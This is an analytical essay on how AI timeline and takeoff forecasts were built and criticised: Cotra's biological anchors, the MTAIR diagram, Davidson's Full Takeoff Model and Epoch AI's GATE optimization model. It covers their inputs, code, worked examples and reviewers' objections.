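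Multiplying: p(x) ∝ Π pᵢ(x)

The short-horizon anchor has a median of 10³¹ FLOP and the long-horizon anchor 10³⁸. Averaging two such bell curves leaves one hump around each value. Multiplying them produces a single, narrower hump halfway between on a log scale, at about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is unlikely under both anchors. Roodman reasoned that this is the least unlikely value if both anchors are partly right.

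The choice greatly changes the forecast. Multiplying all six anchors, with equal weights and the same bell curves, gives a median of 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP and a standard deviation of only 0.8 orders of magnitude. Assuming software halves the requirement every two years, the chance that TAI is affordable by 2036 falls from 20% to about 0.2%.

Readers of the review defended Cotra's method, and they were right about how she used the anchors, which are rival hypotheses. The first TAI can't need both a short and a long horizon, so a reader who is unsure which is correct should average them. Multiplying would make sense if each anchor were an independent measurement of the requirement. Roodman mainly wanted one framework that reconciled the anchors. He proposed modeling two levels of training, with an individual AI's learning inside a search for better designs, much as an animal's learning takes place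 inside evolution. He could criticize Cotra's logic without her files, but his alternative depended on a model in Guesstimate, a web spreadsheet whose cells can hold distributions, and one reader reported that the link to it did not work.

Jennifer Lin's *Biological anchors external review* (2022) challenged assumptions behind the whole model, which didn't require the notebook or the spreadsheets. Lin gave reasons why the AI designs of 2022 might never scale to human-level AI, however much computation developers used. She also questioned whether the evolution anchor is an upper limit. Repeating evolution's search works only if researchers can define a set of possible designs that contains a successful one and is small enough to search, and nobody knows how to do that.

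Cotra's spreadsheet accounts even for this objection, with a 10% chance that every anchor was too low. A commenter on *A review of the bio anchors report* (2022), Lin's repost of her own work, suggested that Lin would raise that chance to about 50% and that the dispute came down to differing intuitions. At 50%, the chance of affordable TAI falls from 18% to 10% by 2036 and from 78% to 43% by 2100, so the model no longer has a median date this century.

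The collection *AI timelines by bio anchors* (2022) lists several other critiques, at least three of them about the evolution anchor. That anchor contributes almost nothing to the probability for 2036, although it matters for the claim that TAI will be affordable by 2100. Reviewers were evidently drawn to the model's strangest assumption. None of the objections from Barnett, Roodman or Lin concerns the code, perhaps because the code was sound or because reviewers concentrated on the assumptions.

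### The 2026 argument over what went wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defended most of the model and blamed its late forecast date mainly on one input. Cotra had expected software efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI later estimated 200%, which means it tripled each year. Alexander attributed the mistake to her reliance on the image recognition study, saying that progress on such an easy task was much slower than at the frontier of AI.

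Alexander thought correcting this one input would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations of about 2030. His evidence was a re-run of Davidson's later model with several updated inputs. In Cotra's spreadsheet, a faster trend would have changed the forecast little by itself, because she capped total software improvement at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor.

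If software efficiency triples every year, it reaches the 100-fold limit in a little over four years. In the hand calculation, Cotra's settings give a median of 2047, somewhat earlier than the full model's 2052. Tripling efficiency every year moves the median only to 2046 if the limits stay, but to 2033 if they are removed. Hadshar had also found that slowing the tournament's software trend did not significantly change the output. Someone testing one input at a time could easily have concluded that software progress hardly mattered.

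The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had nearly identified the problem years earlier. He argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, chiefly the falling price of computation, and mentioned in passing that Cotra's software forecast was based on a single paper. Alexander considered this right in spirit, although the main error turned out to be in software. Alexander also agreed with Hobbhahn that the trends should have been distributions, and suggested that a formal sensitivity analysis might then have shown that software was a crucial input. That analysis would have had to vary the limits as well as the rate.

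Alexander also claimed that the odd anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest cancel out. He wrote that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the results. This is roughly true of the median, which moves from 2047 to 2044 in the hand calculation when the medium-horizon anchor gets all the weight. But the chance of affordable TAI by 2036 falls from 20% to 11%, which matters because Open Philanthropy commissioned the work mainly to learn about early dates.

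*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) argues that averaging cannot rescue poor estimates. It compares the model to a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. The errors don't cancel this way if one guess has no connection to reality. The essay's main example is the evolution anchor, where nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation even though they had no bearing on how humans evolved. The essay argues that an author who includes such an anchor has a faulty way of producing estimates, which casts doubt on the other estimates too.

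The essay sides with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who argued in 2021 that biological quantities could not be used to predict when AI would arrive and that a new approach would probably make the calculation obsolete. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report did not make. In 2026, the dispute turned to test-time compute, or letting an AI do more computation while it answers a question. Alexander considered it too small a change to vindicate Yudkowsky. *Contra Alexander's half defence* credits it with much of the recent speedup, noting that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. A commenter objected that test-time compute soon becomes more expensive than hiring people,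 so it could not replace growth in training.

The exchange also brought out a flaw that apparently nobody had discussed in more than five years. To compare AI with the brain, Cotra had looked at how human inventions compare with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whom Alexander quoted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the machine learning of 2020 and would have given nearly the same result 20 years earlier or later.

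If so, it is unclear why software progress should start reducing the requirement in 2020. Had Cotra dated the same estimate to 2000, a three-year halving time would have reduced it about 100-fold before the forecast began. This flaw could be found without code or new data by carefully checking which evidence supported the number labeled "2020".

### A diagram without a date

A commenter on *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* described having a similar difficulty with a 2015 report on demand for carbon fiber. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than 1,000, so the commenter drew a flowchart of possible pathways instead of giving a number.

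The MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risks) also began with a diagram. Its *Paths to High-Level Machine Intelligence* appeared in September 2021, a year after Cotra's draft, and covers several routes to AI that could do most human work. The team used Analytica, a program in which users draw boxes for causes and effects and connect them with arrows. Each box can also hold a number, a distribution or a formula. The project went beyond rebuilding Cotra's model in another tool, and estimates like hers would fill only some of the boxes.

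The team planned to publish the structure first and the numbers in a second phase. Readers who admired the diagram asked for a version that let them open sections, see an explanation of each box and enter their own values. The team replied that Analytica could already do this and that they had built a dashboard for it, which they were saving for the second phase. Some explanations were still blank, and the team had done little of the quantitative work or the formal collection of expert opinions. They had avoided Analytica's web version because it was clunky and buggy. One reader could not find the interactive diagram, or even an image sharp enough to read.

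Readers could use Cotra's files to reproduce a date and then argue about the weights. MTAIR gave them no forecast to reproduce, though they could argue about which causes were missing. The forecast was missing because of the order in which the team had decided to work and a shortage of people. Analytica itself can calculate with distributions and run Monte Carlo simulations. The team's choice of a diagramming tool fits its plan, so this case supports the view that authors choose tools to suit the structure they already want.

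### Do adjustable inputs only repeat the user's intuition?

Yudkowsky put this objection to Kokotajlo, asking why, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, forecasters don't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo answered that for him the order was reversed and that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he added that the change was hard to attribute exactly. He agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions. He saw his own models as a way to express, refine and sometimes change his intuitions.

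Kokotajlo's memory of changing his mind years earlier is weak evidence, but Hobbhahn described his own work in similar terms soon after doing it. Hobbhahn said that he first listed his disagreements with Cotra's report and then changed the model, and that he would have argued for later dates if those disagreements had implied them.

Yet Hobbhahn also gives the clearest example of what Yudkowsky had in mind. Besides his best guess, he published an "independent impression" with a median of 2041, meant to allow for wars, pandemics and other disruptions. The model had no inputs for these, so he adjusted the anchors' weights, which should describe how much computation TAI needs, until the final distribution looked right. He told readers to ignore the weights and look only at the result.

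The tournament offers a better test, because the superforecasters gave their inputs without seeing how those would affect the spreadsheet's output. In a survey at the end, their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, while their inputs gave about 35% in Cotra's model, so the spreadsheet did not reproduce their intuition. But it still contained Cotra's training requirement, which they had not been asked about and, as Hadshar notes, would probably have rejected.

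The objection therefore applies to some inputs more than others. In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Kokotajlo praised the model for assuming almost nothing. Someone who believes that data is the main obstacle, for example, can raise the training requirement and replace the software trend with a trend in data collection. This flexibility also makes it easy to fit the training requirement to a preferred date, since the requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude and nobody can measure it before TAI exists. Forecasts of spending, prices and software progress are harder to fit this way because new data can contradict them within a few years, as it did the superforecasters' forecast of a $35 million training run and Cotra's forecast of 30% a year for software.

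## The Full Takeoff Model: a sheet of inputs, a Python simulation and a website

Cotra's spreadsheet sets the paths of spending, hardware and software in advance, so better AI never speeds them up. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, took the idea of a training requirement from biological anchors but let all three respond to AI. In his Full Takeoff Model, a Google Sheet holds the inputs, a Python program from Epoch AI runs the simulation, and a website displays the results and lets readers change the settings.

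The simulation gives a date by which AI could automate all cognitive tasks, but Davidson mainly wanted to know how many years earlier it could automate 20% of them. He counted a task as automatable only if organizations could profitably adapt their work to AI within a year of making this a priority, and only if there was enough computing power to replace everyone doing the task. He called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, but AI could reach 5% through a few isolated successes such as driving, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy. Automating 20% would add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output.

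### How the loop works

In each time step, three production functions calculate the output of goods and services, hardware research and software research. According to Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the inputs to each function are capital, labor, effective compute, the level of automation and a measure of general productivity. The results determine how much capital, compute and automation the next step starts with. Labor and general productivity follow paths that these results do not affect.

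Part of the world's computing power goes into the largest training run, and the effective compute of that run determines which tasks AI can do. As AI takes over tasks, the economy produces more and can buy more chips. Hardware and software research also speed up, so each dollar buys more computation and each FLOP achieves more. The next training run therefore has more effective compute, and AI can do more tasks.

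Investment is only partly inside this loop. Users enter growth rates for investment, with faster rates after "wake-up", when investors recognize what AI could earn. By default, wake-up happens when AI can automate 6% of tasks. Firms in the simulation don't weigh costs against profits, so a user who expects investors to hesitate has to enter slower growth.

Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* describes these growth rates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". For example, he guessed that world spending on chips would grow at 22% a year after wake-up. He got this figure by averaging the midpoints of three ranges, which he based on the revenue of the chipmaker TSMC, munitions production in the Second World War, and the time it takes to build a chip factory.

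### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

The production functions have a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), meaning that a single number, ρ, sets how easily one input can replace another. With two equally weighted inputs, X and Z, output is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 1 the inputs are interchangeable and output is their average. The lower ρ is, the more the scarcer input limits output. The standard setting for research tasks is −0.5. At that setting, if X and Z both start at 1, increasing X to 100 raises output only to 3.3, and no amount of X can raise it above 4. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a similar limit for the whole economy. If technology and physical capital stay the same, unlimited cognitive labor raises world output only about fourfold, because it can't replace physical inputs such as the materials in a house.

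In the Full Takeoff Model, when AI takes over a task, the people who did it move immediately to tasks that AI can't do yet. If AI takes over 20% of tasks, each remaining task gets 25% more workers. Total output also rises by 25% if AI increases its own output by the same percentage. Because people switch at once, takeoff is somewhat faster than it would be if they spent time unemployed or retraining.

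Research also gets harder as it progresses. In the standard settings, each doubling of accumulated research produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, which means each doubling of efficiency takes 74% more research than the one before. The number of human researchers therefore has to keep growing to maintain the same pace. If AI did all the research, and the number of AI researchers doubled whenever software efficiency did, each doubling would take 13% less time than the last. Progress would then accelerate without any new chips, unless the research also needed other inputs, such as computing power for experiments.

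### The gap between 20% and 100%

The most important new input is what Davidson called the effective FLOP gap, the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks and that needed for AI that can perform 20% of them. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, but he found anything from one to eight plausible.

He based this on eight considerations, each weighted from 1 to 5, and some of them imply very different gaps. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and if that difference were enough to get from 20% to 100%, the gap would be only one or two orders of magnitude. But AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, took about four orders of magnitude more computation to train than GPT-1, an early language model with a similar number of parameters. Such differences suggest that some jobs will be far harder to automate than others.

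*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside review of the work, objected that some of this evidence measures the wrong thing. AI has surpassed the best human players at Go but still cannot do many ordinary jobs, so the range of skill within Go is weak evidence about the range of difficulty between jobs. The reviewer also noted that several of the estimates are lower bounds, and argued that Davidson should have taken the highest of these instead of averaging them. That would give a larger gap, and so a slower takeoff.

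### Two steps by hand

Suppose that AI starts at 20% automation and that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points, so full automation takes four tenfold increases. At 20%, AI multiplies research and output by 1/0.8, or 1.25. Suppose also that past software research amounts to five years of work by today's researchers without AI, that physical compute triples every year, and that the budget for it also grows in proportion to the previous year's output.

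| | Start | After year 1 | After year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 20% | 32% | 45% |
| Research speed and output, compared with no AI | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.83 |
| Accumulated research, in years of human work | 5 | 6.25 | 7.72 |
| Software efficiency | 1 | 1.32 | 1.72 |
| Physical compute | 1 | 3 | 10.6 |
| Effective compute | 1 | 4.0 | 18.2 |

In the first year, researchers with AI help do 1.25 years of work, which raises the accumulated total to 6.25. Software efficiency becomes (6.25/5)^1.25, or 1.32. Multiplying this by a threefold increase in physical compute gives about four times as much effective compute, an increase of 0.6 orders of magnitude, which adds 12 percentage points of automation. The second year starts from 32%, so research is faster and the larger economy buys 18% more chips than it otherwise would.

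If automation had stayed at 20%, effective compute after two years would be 14.9 instead of 18.2. This small difference compounds, so effective compute reaches the level required for full automation during the sixth year with the loop and during the eighth without it.

This version of the loop would fit in a spreadsheet, with one column per year. The Full Takeoff Model also calculates three outputs, divides capital, labor and compute among them, and tracks research tasks separately because AI may automate them sooner. It limits the largest training run to about 10% of the world's computing power. A Monte Carlo analysis repeats the simulation 10,000 times, which suits a program better than a spreadsheet.

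### What the simulation added

Davidson published estimates at several levels of detail, so it is possible to see how much each addition changed the answer.

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% automation |
|---|---|
| Gap of 4 orders of magnitude divided by a speed of 0.5 a year | 8 |
| Full simulation without help from AI | 12 |
| Full simulation with help from AI | 5 |
| Median of the Monte Carlo analysis | 3 |

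In the full simulation, the feedback loop shortens takeoff from 12 years to 5. The simple division gives an answer closer to 5 years than the simulation does without the loop, because it omits both the bottlenecks that slow takeoff and the AI assistance that speeds it up, and the two omissions partly cancel.

The last reduction, from five years to three, comes from treating the inputs as uncertain. If AI is easy to develop, the gap can't be very large, because full automation is not many orders of magnitude away. This lowers the median gap in the samples to about 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years. Takeoff shortens by another year because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

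In the Monte Carlo analysis, takeoff takes less than 0.8 years in 10% of cases and more than 12.5 years in another 10%. These figures exclude futures in which full automation does not arrive by 2100. In many of the fastest cases, the gap is small and a developer can cross most of it by using a much larger share of the world's existing chips.

The median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than the date Davidson gave for biological anchors. He attributed the difference to higher spending on training, AI help with research, and the option of training AI with less computation and running it with more. For his own probabilities, he adjusted the results by eye to account for what the simulation leaves out. His median for the length of takeoff remained three years, but he gave it a 10% chance of lasting more than 20.

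### Three values for each input

The front page of Epoch AI's public code repository, *Full Takeoff Model*, has instructions for running the model with different inputs. Users copy the Google Sheet, change its values, make the copy public and give the program its address. The sheet has aggressive, best-guess and conservative values. An ordinary run uses the best guesses, while a Monte Carlo run draws from a distribution with the three values as its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

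This format makes it easy to express uncertainty about the growth rates, which Cotra had entered as single numbers. But three percentiles can't describe every opinion, such as the view that the gap is either one order of magnitude or eight, with nothing in between.

The labels can also be misleading, because an "aggressive" value doesn't always make everything happen sooner. For a given training requirement, a smaller gap makes takeoff faster but delays full automation, since AI can't help much with research until later. In Davidson's results, settings that shortened takeoff by two years also delayed full automation by three. The reviewer found this confusing and recommended a warning wherever it might come up, including in the comparisons of aggressive and conservative scenarios.

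A separate tab of the sheet sets rank correlations, which make inputs rise and fall together, so users don't have to assume that the inputs are independent. If two inputs have a rank correlation of 1, the highest draw of one always comes with the highest draw of the other. Another report, which compares nine scenarios, takes the training requirement and the gap from a separate sheet of paired guesses. The pairing prevents someone from combining a low requirement with an impossibly large gap.

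The program's sensitivity test changes one input at a time to its aggressive and conservative values, keeps the others at their best guesses, and ranks the inputs by their effect on the length of takeoff. This suits a sheet with three columns and needs only a few runs per input, but it misses inputs that matter only in combination. In biological anchors, for instance, faster software progress made little difference unless someone also removed the limits on it.

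The reviewer suggested measuring each input's average effect across many settings of the others, and testing inputs in pairs. A suggestion that needed less computation was to calculate how strongly each input correlates with the model's output across the existing Monte Carlo samples. Epoch AI described its own published test as "superficial" and invited people experienced in optimizing large Monte Carlo analyses to get in touch. The invitation suggests that slow runs were a problem, which would have given the team a reason to run only a few tests despite knowing their limits.

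### What the website kept fixed

The website, takeoffspeeds.com, offers a playground, a mathematical description and four reports. Two reports summarize Monte Carlo runs, one of them with a lower training requirement. The others rank the inputs and compare scenarios. Readers can change an input in the playground and see new charts immediately, but they need the sheet and the program to run their own Monte Carlo analysis.

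Daniel Kokotajlo encouraged people to see how hard it was to make the playground match their intuitions. He lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, reduced the gap to a factor of 100 and doubled the returns to software research. The simulation then reached runaway growth in mid-2028, about when he had already expected it. As with Cotra's weights, this agreement shows that the model can represent his view but is little evidence that the view is correct.

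Readers enter the training requirement for full automation, R, and the gap, G. The code then calculates how much effective compute AI needs to automate each smaller share of tasks, using an important assumption that isn't among the inputs.

| Tasks automated | Formula | R = 10³⁶, G = 10⁴ | R = 10³⁹, G = 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | R / G^(9.5/7) | 4 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| 10% | R / G^(8.5/7) | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
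| 20% | R / G | 10³² | 10³² |
| 50% | R / G^(4/7) | 5 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 100% | R | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |

The third column has the standard settings. The last column is for a reader who decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much compute but has not changed their estimate for the first 20%. The formulas still lower the compute needed for the easiest tasks, so AI needs about a twelfth as much effective compute to automate 5% of tasks, and wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier.

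An outside critic noticed this result while using the playground, traced it to the code, and rewrote the formulas so that the requirements for the easiest tasks depended only on the requirement for 20%. With the inputs in the last column, this lengthened takeoff from 8.6 years to 11. The change also stopped harder late tasks from making wake-up earlier. Davidson replied that if tasks are close together in difficulty above 20%, they may well be close together below it too, so the original formulas are not obviously wrong. However, a playground user would not know the model contained these formulas.

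The formulas also conflict with what Davidson had written. He thought the gap between 1% and 20% automation was probably at least about as large as the gap between 20% and 100%, but in the standard settings the first gap is less than two orders of magnitude and the second is four. When the critic adjusted the new formulas to match Davidson's stated view, full automation arrived more than two years earlier in the model.

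The critic's wider complaint was that changing one input at a time in the playground can't show how things are related in the real world. For example, whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate might also make it harder for AI to replace people in research. The critic increased the gap to 10⁷, lowered ρ for research from −0.5 to −1.25 and switched off the option of trading training computation for running computation. Takeoff became slower and full automation came later, contrary to Davidson's general rule that a slower takeoff means an earlier arrival.

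Addressing some objections to the model's structure would require new equations. The simulation multiplies hardware by software, so a better algorithm gives the same proportional gain at any scale. The reviewer cited evidence that transformers, the design behind modern language models, gain more from extra computation than an older design does. If that pattern continued from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, the simulation would underestimate the benefit of transformers by a factor of about 150. The reviewer also wanted explicit delays between inventing a technology and using it, because growth can't accelerate without limit if every advance takes a minimum time to deploy.

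### Reading the code and comparing the documents

The repository gives commands for every type of analysis, so anyone comfortable with a command line can re-run the model. But its front page has a warning that reads "Work in progress! I don't recommend looking at the code right now," along with a note that the code needs cleaning up and a pointer to one core file for curious readers. The critic got further with help from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, who pointed out where the code was and offered to answer questions.

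The reviewer worked from the report's main sections, the mathematical description and the playground. That material was enough to find problems with the evidence and the equations, but not to confirm that the program follows the equations or to notice how the automation thresholds depend on each other.

The published documents are also inconsistent in places. The summary of one section of the *Takeoff speeds report* says that the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run grows at about 75% after wake-up. The detailed discussion gives 110%, which matches the playground's standard value of 1.1. Elsewhere, Davidson caps spending on computation at 10% of world output but then writes "Why 30%?", and a footnote still uses 30%. In both cases, he probably changed an assumption without updating all the text.

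The published results also differ. A development copy of the website's description gives a median date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, while Davidson's summary gives 2043 and 2.9 years. The summary also gives two figures for the 90th percentile of takeoff length, 12.5 years in a table and about 11 in the text. These differences are too small to affect his conclusions, but anyone trying to reproduce the results needs to know which version of the inputs produced them.

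Some of the review's concerns no longer applied by the time of publication. The reviewer had complained that the option of trading training computation for running computation was switched off, even though the results were very sensitive to it. Davidson's summary lists this option as one reason his median date is earlier than Cotra's, so he must have switched it on.

The reviewer also wanted the model tested against reality, for example by starting the simulation in 2012 and seeing how well it predicted the next ten years, and suggested picking out surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. Evidence against one group of inputs came before then, when Epoch AI estimated that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original settings.

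### The 2025 re-run

In February 2025, an outside forecaster updated the model with Epoch AI's newer estimates and a guess about how much AI research 2024 systems could automate.

| Input | Original | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the share of chips used for training | 0.5475 | 1.5 |
| The same growth after wake-up | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Growth in the share of resources for hardware research | 0.01 | 0.14 |
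| Growth in the share of resources for software research | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| Training requirement for full automation, in FLOP | 10³⁶ | 2 × 10³² |

The growth rates came from measured trends, but the training requirement depended much more on judgment. The forecaster estimated that the best systems of 2024 had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's figures imply that going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so this starting point gave a requirement 5,000 times lower than the original. The forecaster admitted that the 2.5% figure was hard to ground in data and thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable.

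With the original inputs, the playground gave full automation in 2040. Changing only the growth rates moved this to late 2034, changing only the training requirement moved it to 2032, and changing both moved it to late 2028. The period between 20% and 100% automation shrank from about four years to two or three. The forecaster's headline date, however, was "around 2030". It appears to be the average of three scenario dates that did not come from the simulation: 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. The earliest scenario had AI automating all tasks by the end of 2026, but that year is almost over and this has not happened.

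The forecaster worked out these scenarios in spreadsheets because the playground was poorly suited to precise readings and fine adjustments. The spreadsheets had no feedback loops. Instead, the forecaster entered growth rates for each year and added a burst of AI-driven progress by hand near the end, because in the simulation AI contributes little to research until about a year before full automation. The central scenario's date was close to the simulation's late 2028, so leaving out the feedback loops probably did not affect that date much.

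One input behaved differently in the playground than in the spreadsheet. For the aggressive scenario, the forecaster reduced the gap between 1% and 100% automation from 6 to 4.5 orders of magnitude. In the playground, a smaller gap delays full automation because early AI systems contribute less to research. The spreadsheet didn't include that contribution, so the smaller gap only lowered the training requirement and brought the date forward. This is the clearest sign so far that the tool affected a model's structure, although the forecaster knew about the difference and explained it in a footnote.

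The re-run may also contain a units error. The forecaster took 1.4 to mean growth of 140% a year, or 2.4-fold. The *Takeoff speeds report* states that its growth rates are continuous, which would make 1.4 about fourfold growth a year. The playground's value of 1.1 after wake-up fits this reading, since Davidson derived it from a tenfold increase every two years. If the code follows the same convention, the re-run used faster growth than its author intended and its dates are too early.

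Nobody mentioned this in the replies. One reader was surprised to find no discussion and puzzled that the post had received a tenth as many votes as a fictional story about an AI takeover, but had not checked the logic closely either. Others discussed whether training would cost more than the post assumed. One asked for the file containing the inputs, and the forecaster posted a link to it, but nobody reported running it.

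## GATE: an economic model solved by numerical optimization

Users of the Full Takeoff Model enter how fast investment in AI grows. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that calculates the investment instead. An imaginary planner looks ahead over the whole future and chooses the spending that makes people best off. GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, where "endogenous" means determined inside the model. Epoch AI released the model in March 2025 with an interactive playground.

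### From spending to output

The AI development module, one of three in GATE, turns spending on chips, hardware research and software research into effective compute. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware improves only chips bought later. By default, software can become at most 10,000 times more efficient, and a dollar can buy at most 100,000 times more computation than in 2025.

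Buying chips quickly costs extra because chip factories take about two years to build and suppliers can't expand overnight. If x is the year's purchases as a fraction of the existing stock, these adjustment costs multiply the price of each chip by

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x

Buying new chips equal to 30% of the existing stock, which only replaces those that wear out in a year, costs 2.3 times the basic price. Buying 100% costs 10 times as much as the basic price, and buying 200% costs 39 times as much. Adjustment costs for ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, rise less steeply.

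The automation module divides effective compute between training AI and running it. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. Above a threshold, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do every task at 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI took this requirement from Cotra's report, though it is closer to Davidson's 10³⁶ than to the middle of Cotra's distribution. Using more compute to run the AI can partly replace training. At the limit, a system can do tasks that would otherwise need about 300 times as much training compute, but running it on those tasks takes 100,000 times as much compute.

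The production module converts the computation used for running AI into a number of AI workers, and calculates output as

Y = A × E^0.65 × K^0.35

K is ordinary capital. E is effective labor, which combines human and AI work across all tasks with a CES function, so the scarcest kind of work limits how much the rest can add to output. A is general productivity, which stays constant. Some of the output pays for more chips and research.

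### Choosing investment instead of assuming it

The planner maximizes total welfare, the sum over all years of

e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person in year t, and g is population growth. The discount rate β (5% by default) gives later welfare less weight, and η (1.45 by default) makes extra consumption matter less to people who already consume a lot.

A two-year example shows how this differs from a preset rule. An economy produces 100 units each year, and every unit invested in AI in the first year adds R units of output in the second. The preset rule is to invest 2% of output until AI has proved profitable. The planner instead invests 50 × (1 − 1/R) units, which maximizes welfare, log c₁ + log c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are consumption in the two years.

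| Return, R | Investment under the rule | Consumption in each year | Planner's investment | Consumption in each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2 | 98, then 102 | 4.5 | 95.5, then 105 |
| 3 | 2 | 98, then 106 | 33 | 67, then 200 |

In the first year, the economy is the same in both rows, but the planner invests seven times as much in the second because of what will happen a year later. The Full Takeoff Model's wake-up rule can describe hesitant investors, but it doesn't account for changes in the profits they expect. The planner responds to future profits, but it foresees them more clearly than real investors can.

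Growth economists used planners like this long before anyone modeled AI with them. Erdil and colleagues describe GATE as a standard growth model with more things to invest in, and they chose a planner partly to keep the calculation simple. The economist Ben Golub, whose review Epoch AI published, points out that the planner's choices match those of markets if the markets are complete enough, except for research that benefits other companies. The model's structure therefore seems to have come from economics, and solving it required an optimizer.

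### How the solver finds a plan

The model is too complicated to solve with algebra, so the solver uses gradient descent. It starts with a guess at the plan and calculates how welfare would change if each number in the plan changed slightly. It then adjusts all the numbers to raise welfare, and repeats the process until it reaches a set number of rounds or further small changes make almost no difference.

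GATE runs in one-year steps, with five free choices in each year. Four divide output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and the last share is whatever remains. The fifth divides compute between training and running AI. GATE optimizes over 160 years but reports only the first 80, because if the optimization ended in year 80, investment would stop as that year approached. Extending it beyond 160 years made a negligible difference.

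A full plan therefore contains 800 numbers. Formulas assign people and AI workers to tasks, so the solver doesn't have to search for those assignments. GATE approximates the continuous range of tasks with 20 points when assigning AI workers, and with 100 points when assigning people and adding up the work.

The paper does not name the programming language or optimization software. A spreadsheet could simulate one plan, but the solver has to test and improve a plan many times while a playground user waits.

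The yearly steps also expose a small inconsistency in the inputs. According to Epoch AI's documentation, software efficiency doubles about every 16 months, which is entered as growth of 70% a year, the correct rate for annual compounding. Hardware efficiency doubles about every 2.5 years, which is entered as 27.5%, the correct rate for continuous compounding. Hardware efficiency would therefore take 2.9 years to double if the code compounds annually, and software efficiency would take only 12 months if it compounds continuously.

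### What the optimizer requires

Gradient descent works best when small changes in the plan cause small changes in welfare. The functions don't have to be perfectly smooth. GATE's automation curve has sharp corners where it starts to rise and where it reaches 100%, but sudden jumps and flat stretches cause more trouble than corners. Erdil and colleagues advise particular caution with η, with the ease of substituting one task for another, and with the gap in training compute between the start of further automation and its completion. If that gap is too small, automation becomes "jumpy".

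The welfare formula becomes nearly flat when people are very rich. With η at 1.45, raising consumption to ten times today's level adds 1.43 units of welfare a year, and any further increase can add at most another 0.79. Two extremely rich futures therefore differ little in welfare, which gives the solver little basis for choosing between them.

The method also influenced which feedback loops the model includes. In GATE, AI raises output by doing people's work but does not speed up technological progress outside AI. The paper says that economists are especially interested in this effect and that omitting it may make the growth estimates too low. It was left out because including it would often lead to unlimited consumption, which is hard to analyze when a household is maximizing its welfare. This is direct evidence that the method kept the loop out of the model, but a different tool might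 not have changed the decision. Davidson's simulation also sets general productivity in advance, even though a time-stepping program could easily have included the loop.

In the basic version, the planner also knows exactly how automation will unfold. Optimization does not require this, but planning under uncertainty takes more computation because the planner needs a separate plan for each future that is still possible.

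### Uncertainty, displaced workers and research spillovers

Epoch AI added an option for uncertainty, in which users list several possible limits on the share of tasks AI can ever do and give each a probability. The planner learns that a limit was wrong only when AI passes it. In the two-year example, if AI investment has a 50% chance of returning 3 and a 50% chance of returning nothing, the planner invests 11 units instead of 33. With a guaranteed return of 1.5, the same average, it would invest 17, so risk aversion accounts for the drop from 17 to 11.

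In GATE, the highest automation limit on the user's list is always the true one. If the list includes full automation, then full automation is always possible in the model, though the planner's doubts about it can delay it.

Another option stops workers from switching to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. By default, they switch immediately, as in the Full Takeoff Model. Under the production formula, when AI supplies unlimited labor for half of all tasks and capital is fixed, output is 3.1 times its level without AI if workers switch and 2 times if they don't.

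Reality is somewhere in between, but Erdil and colleagues postponed the intermediate cases because decisions about workers and investment would then depend on each other over time. This dependence makes those cases much harder to add to a model solved by optimization, whereas a time-stepping simulation could move, say, 10% of displaced workers each year with one extra line of code.

The remaining option covers research spillovers. Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it than the planner would. The option lowers the research returns that the planner assumes, by a factor called the R&D wedge. According to the paper, the solver first computes the entire plan using the low estimate and then simulates it with the true returns, so the plan is never revised when research goes better than expected. Making a new plan every year would fix this, but the authors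 thought it would take too much computation for this release.

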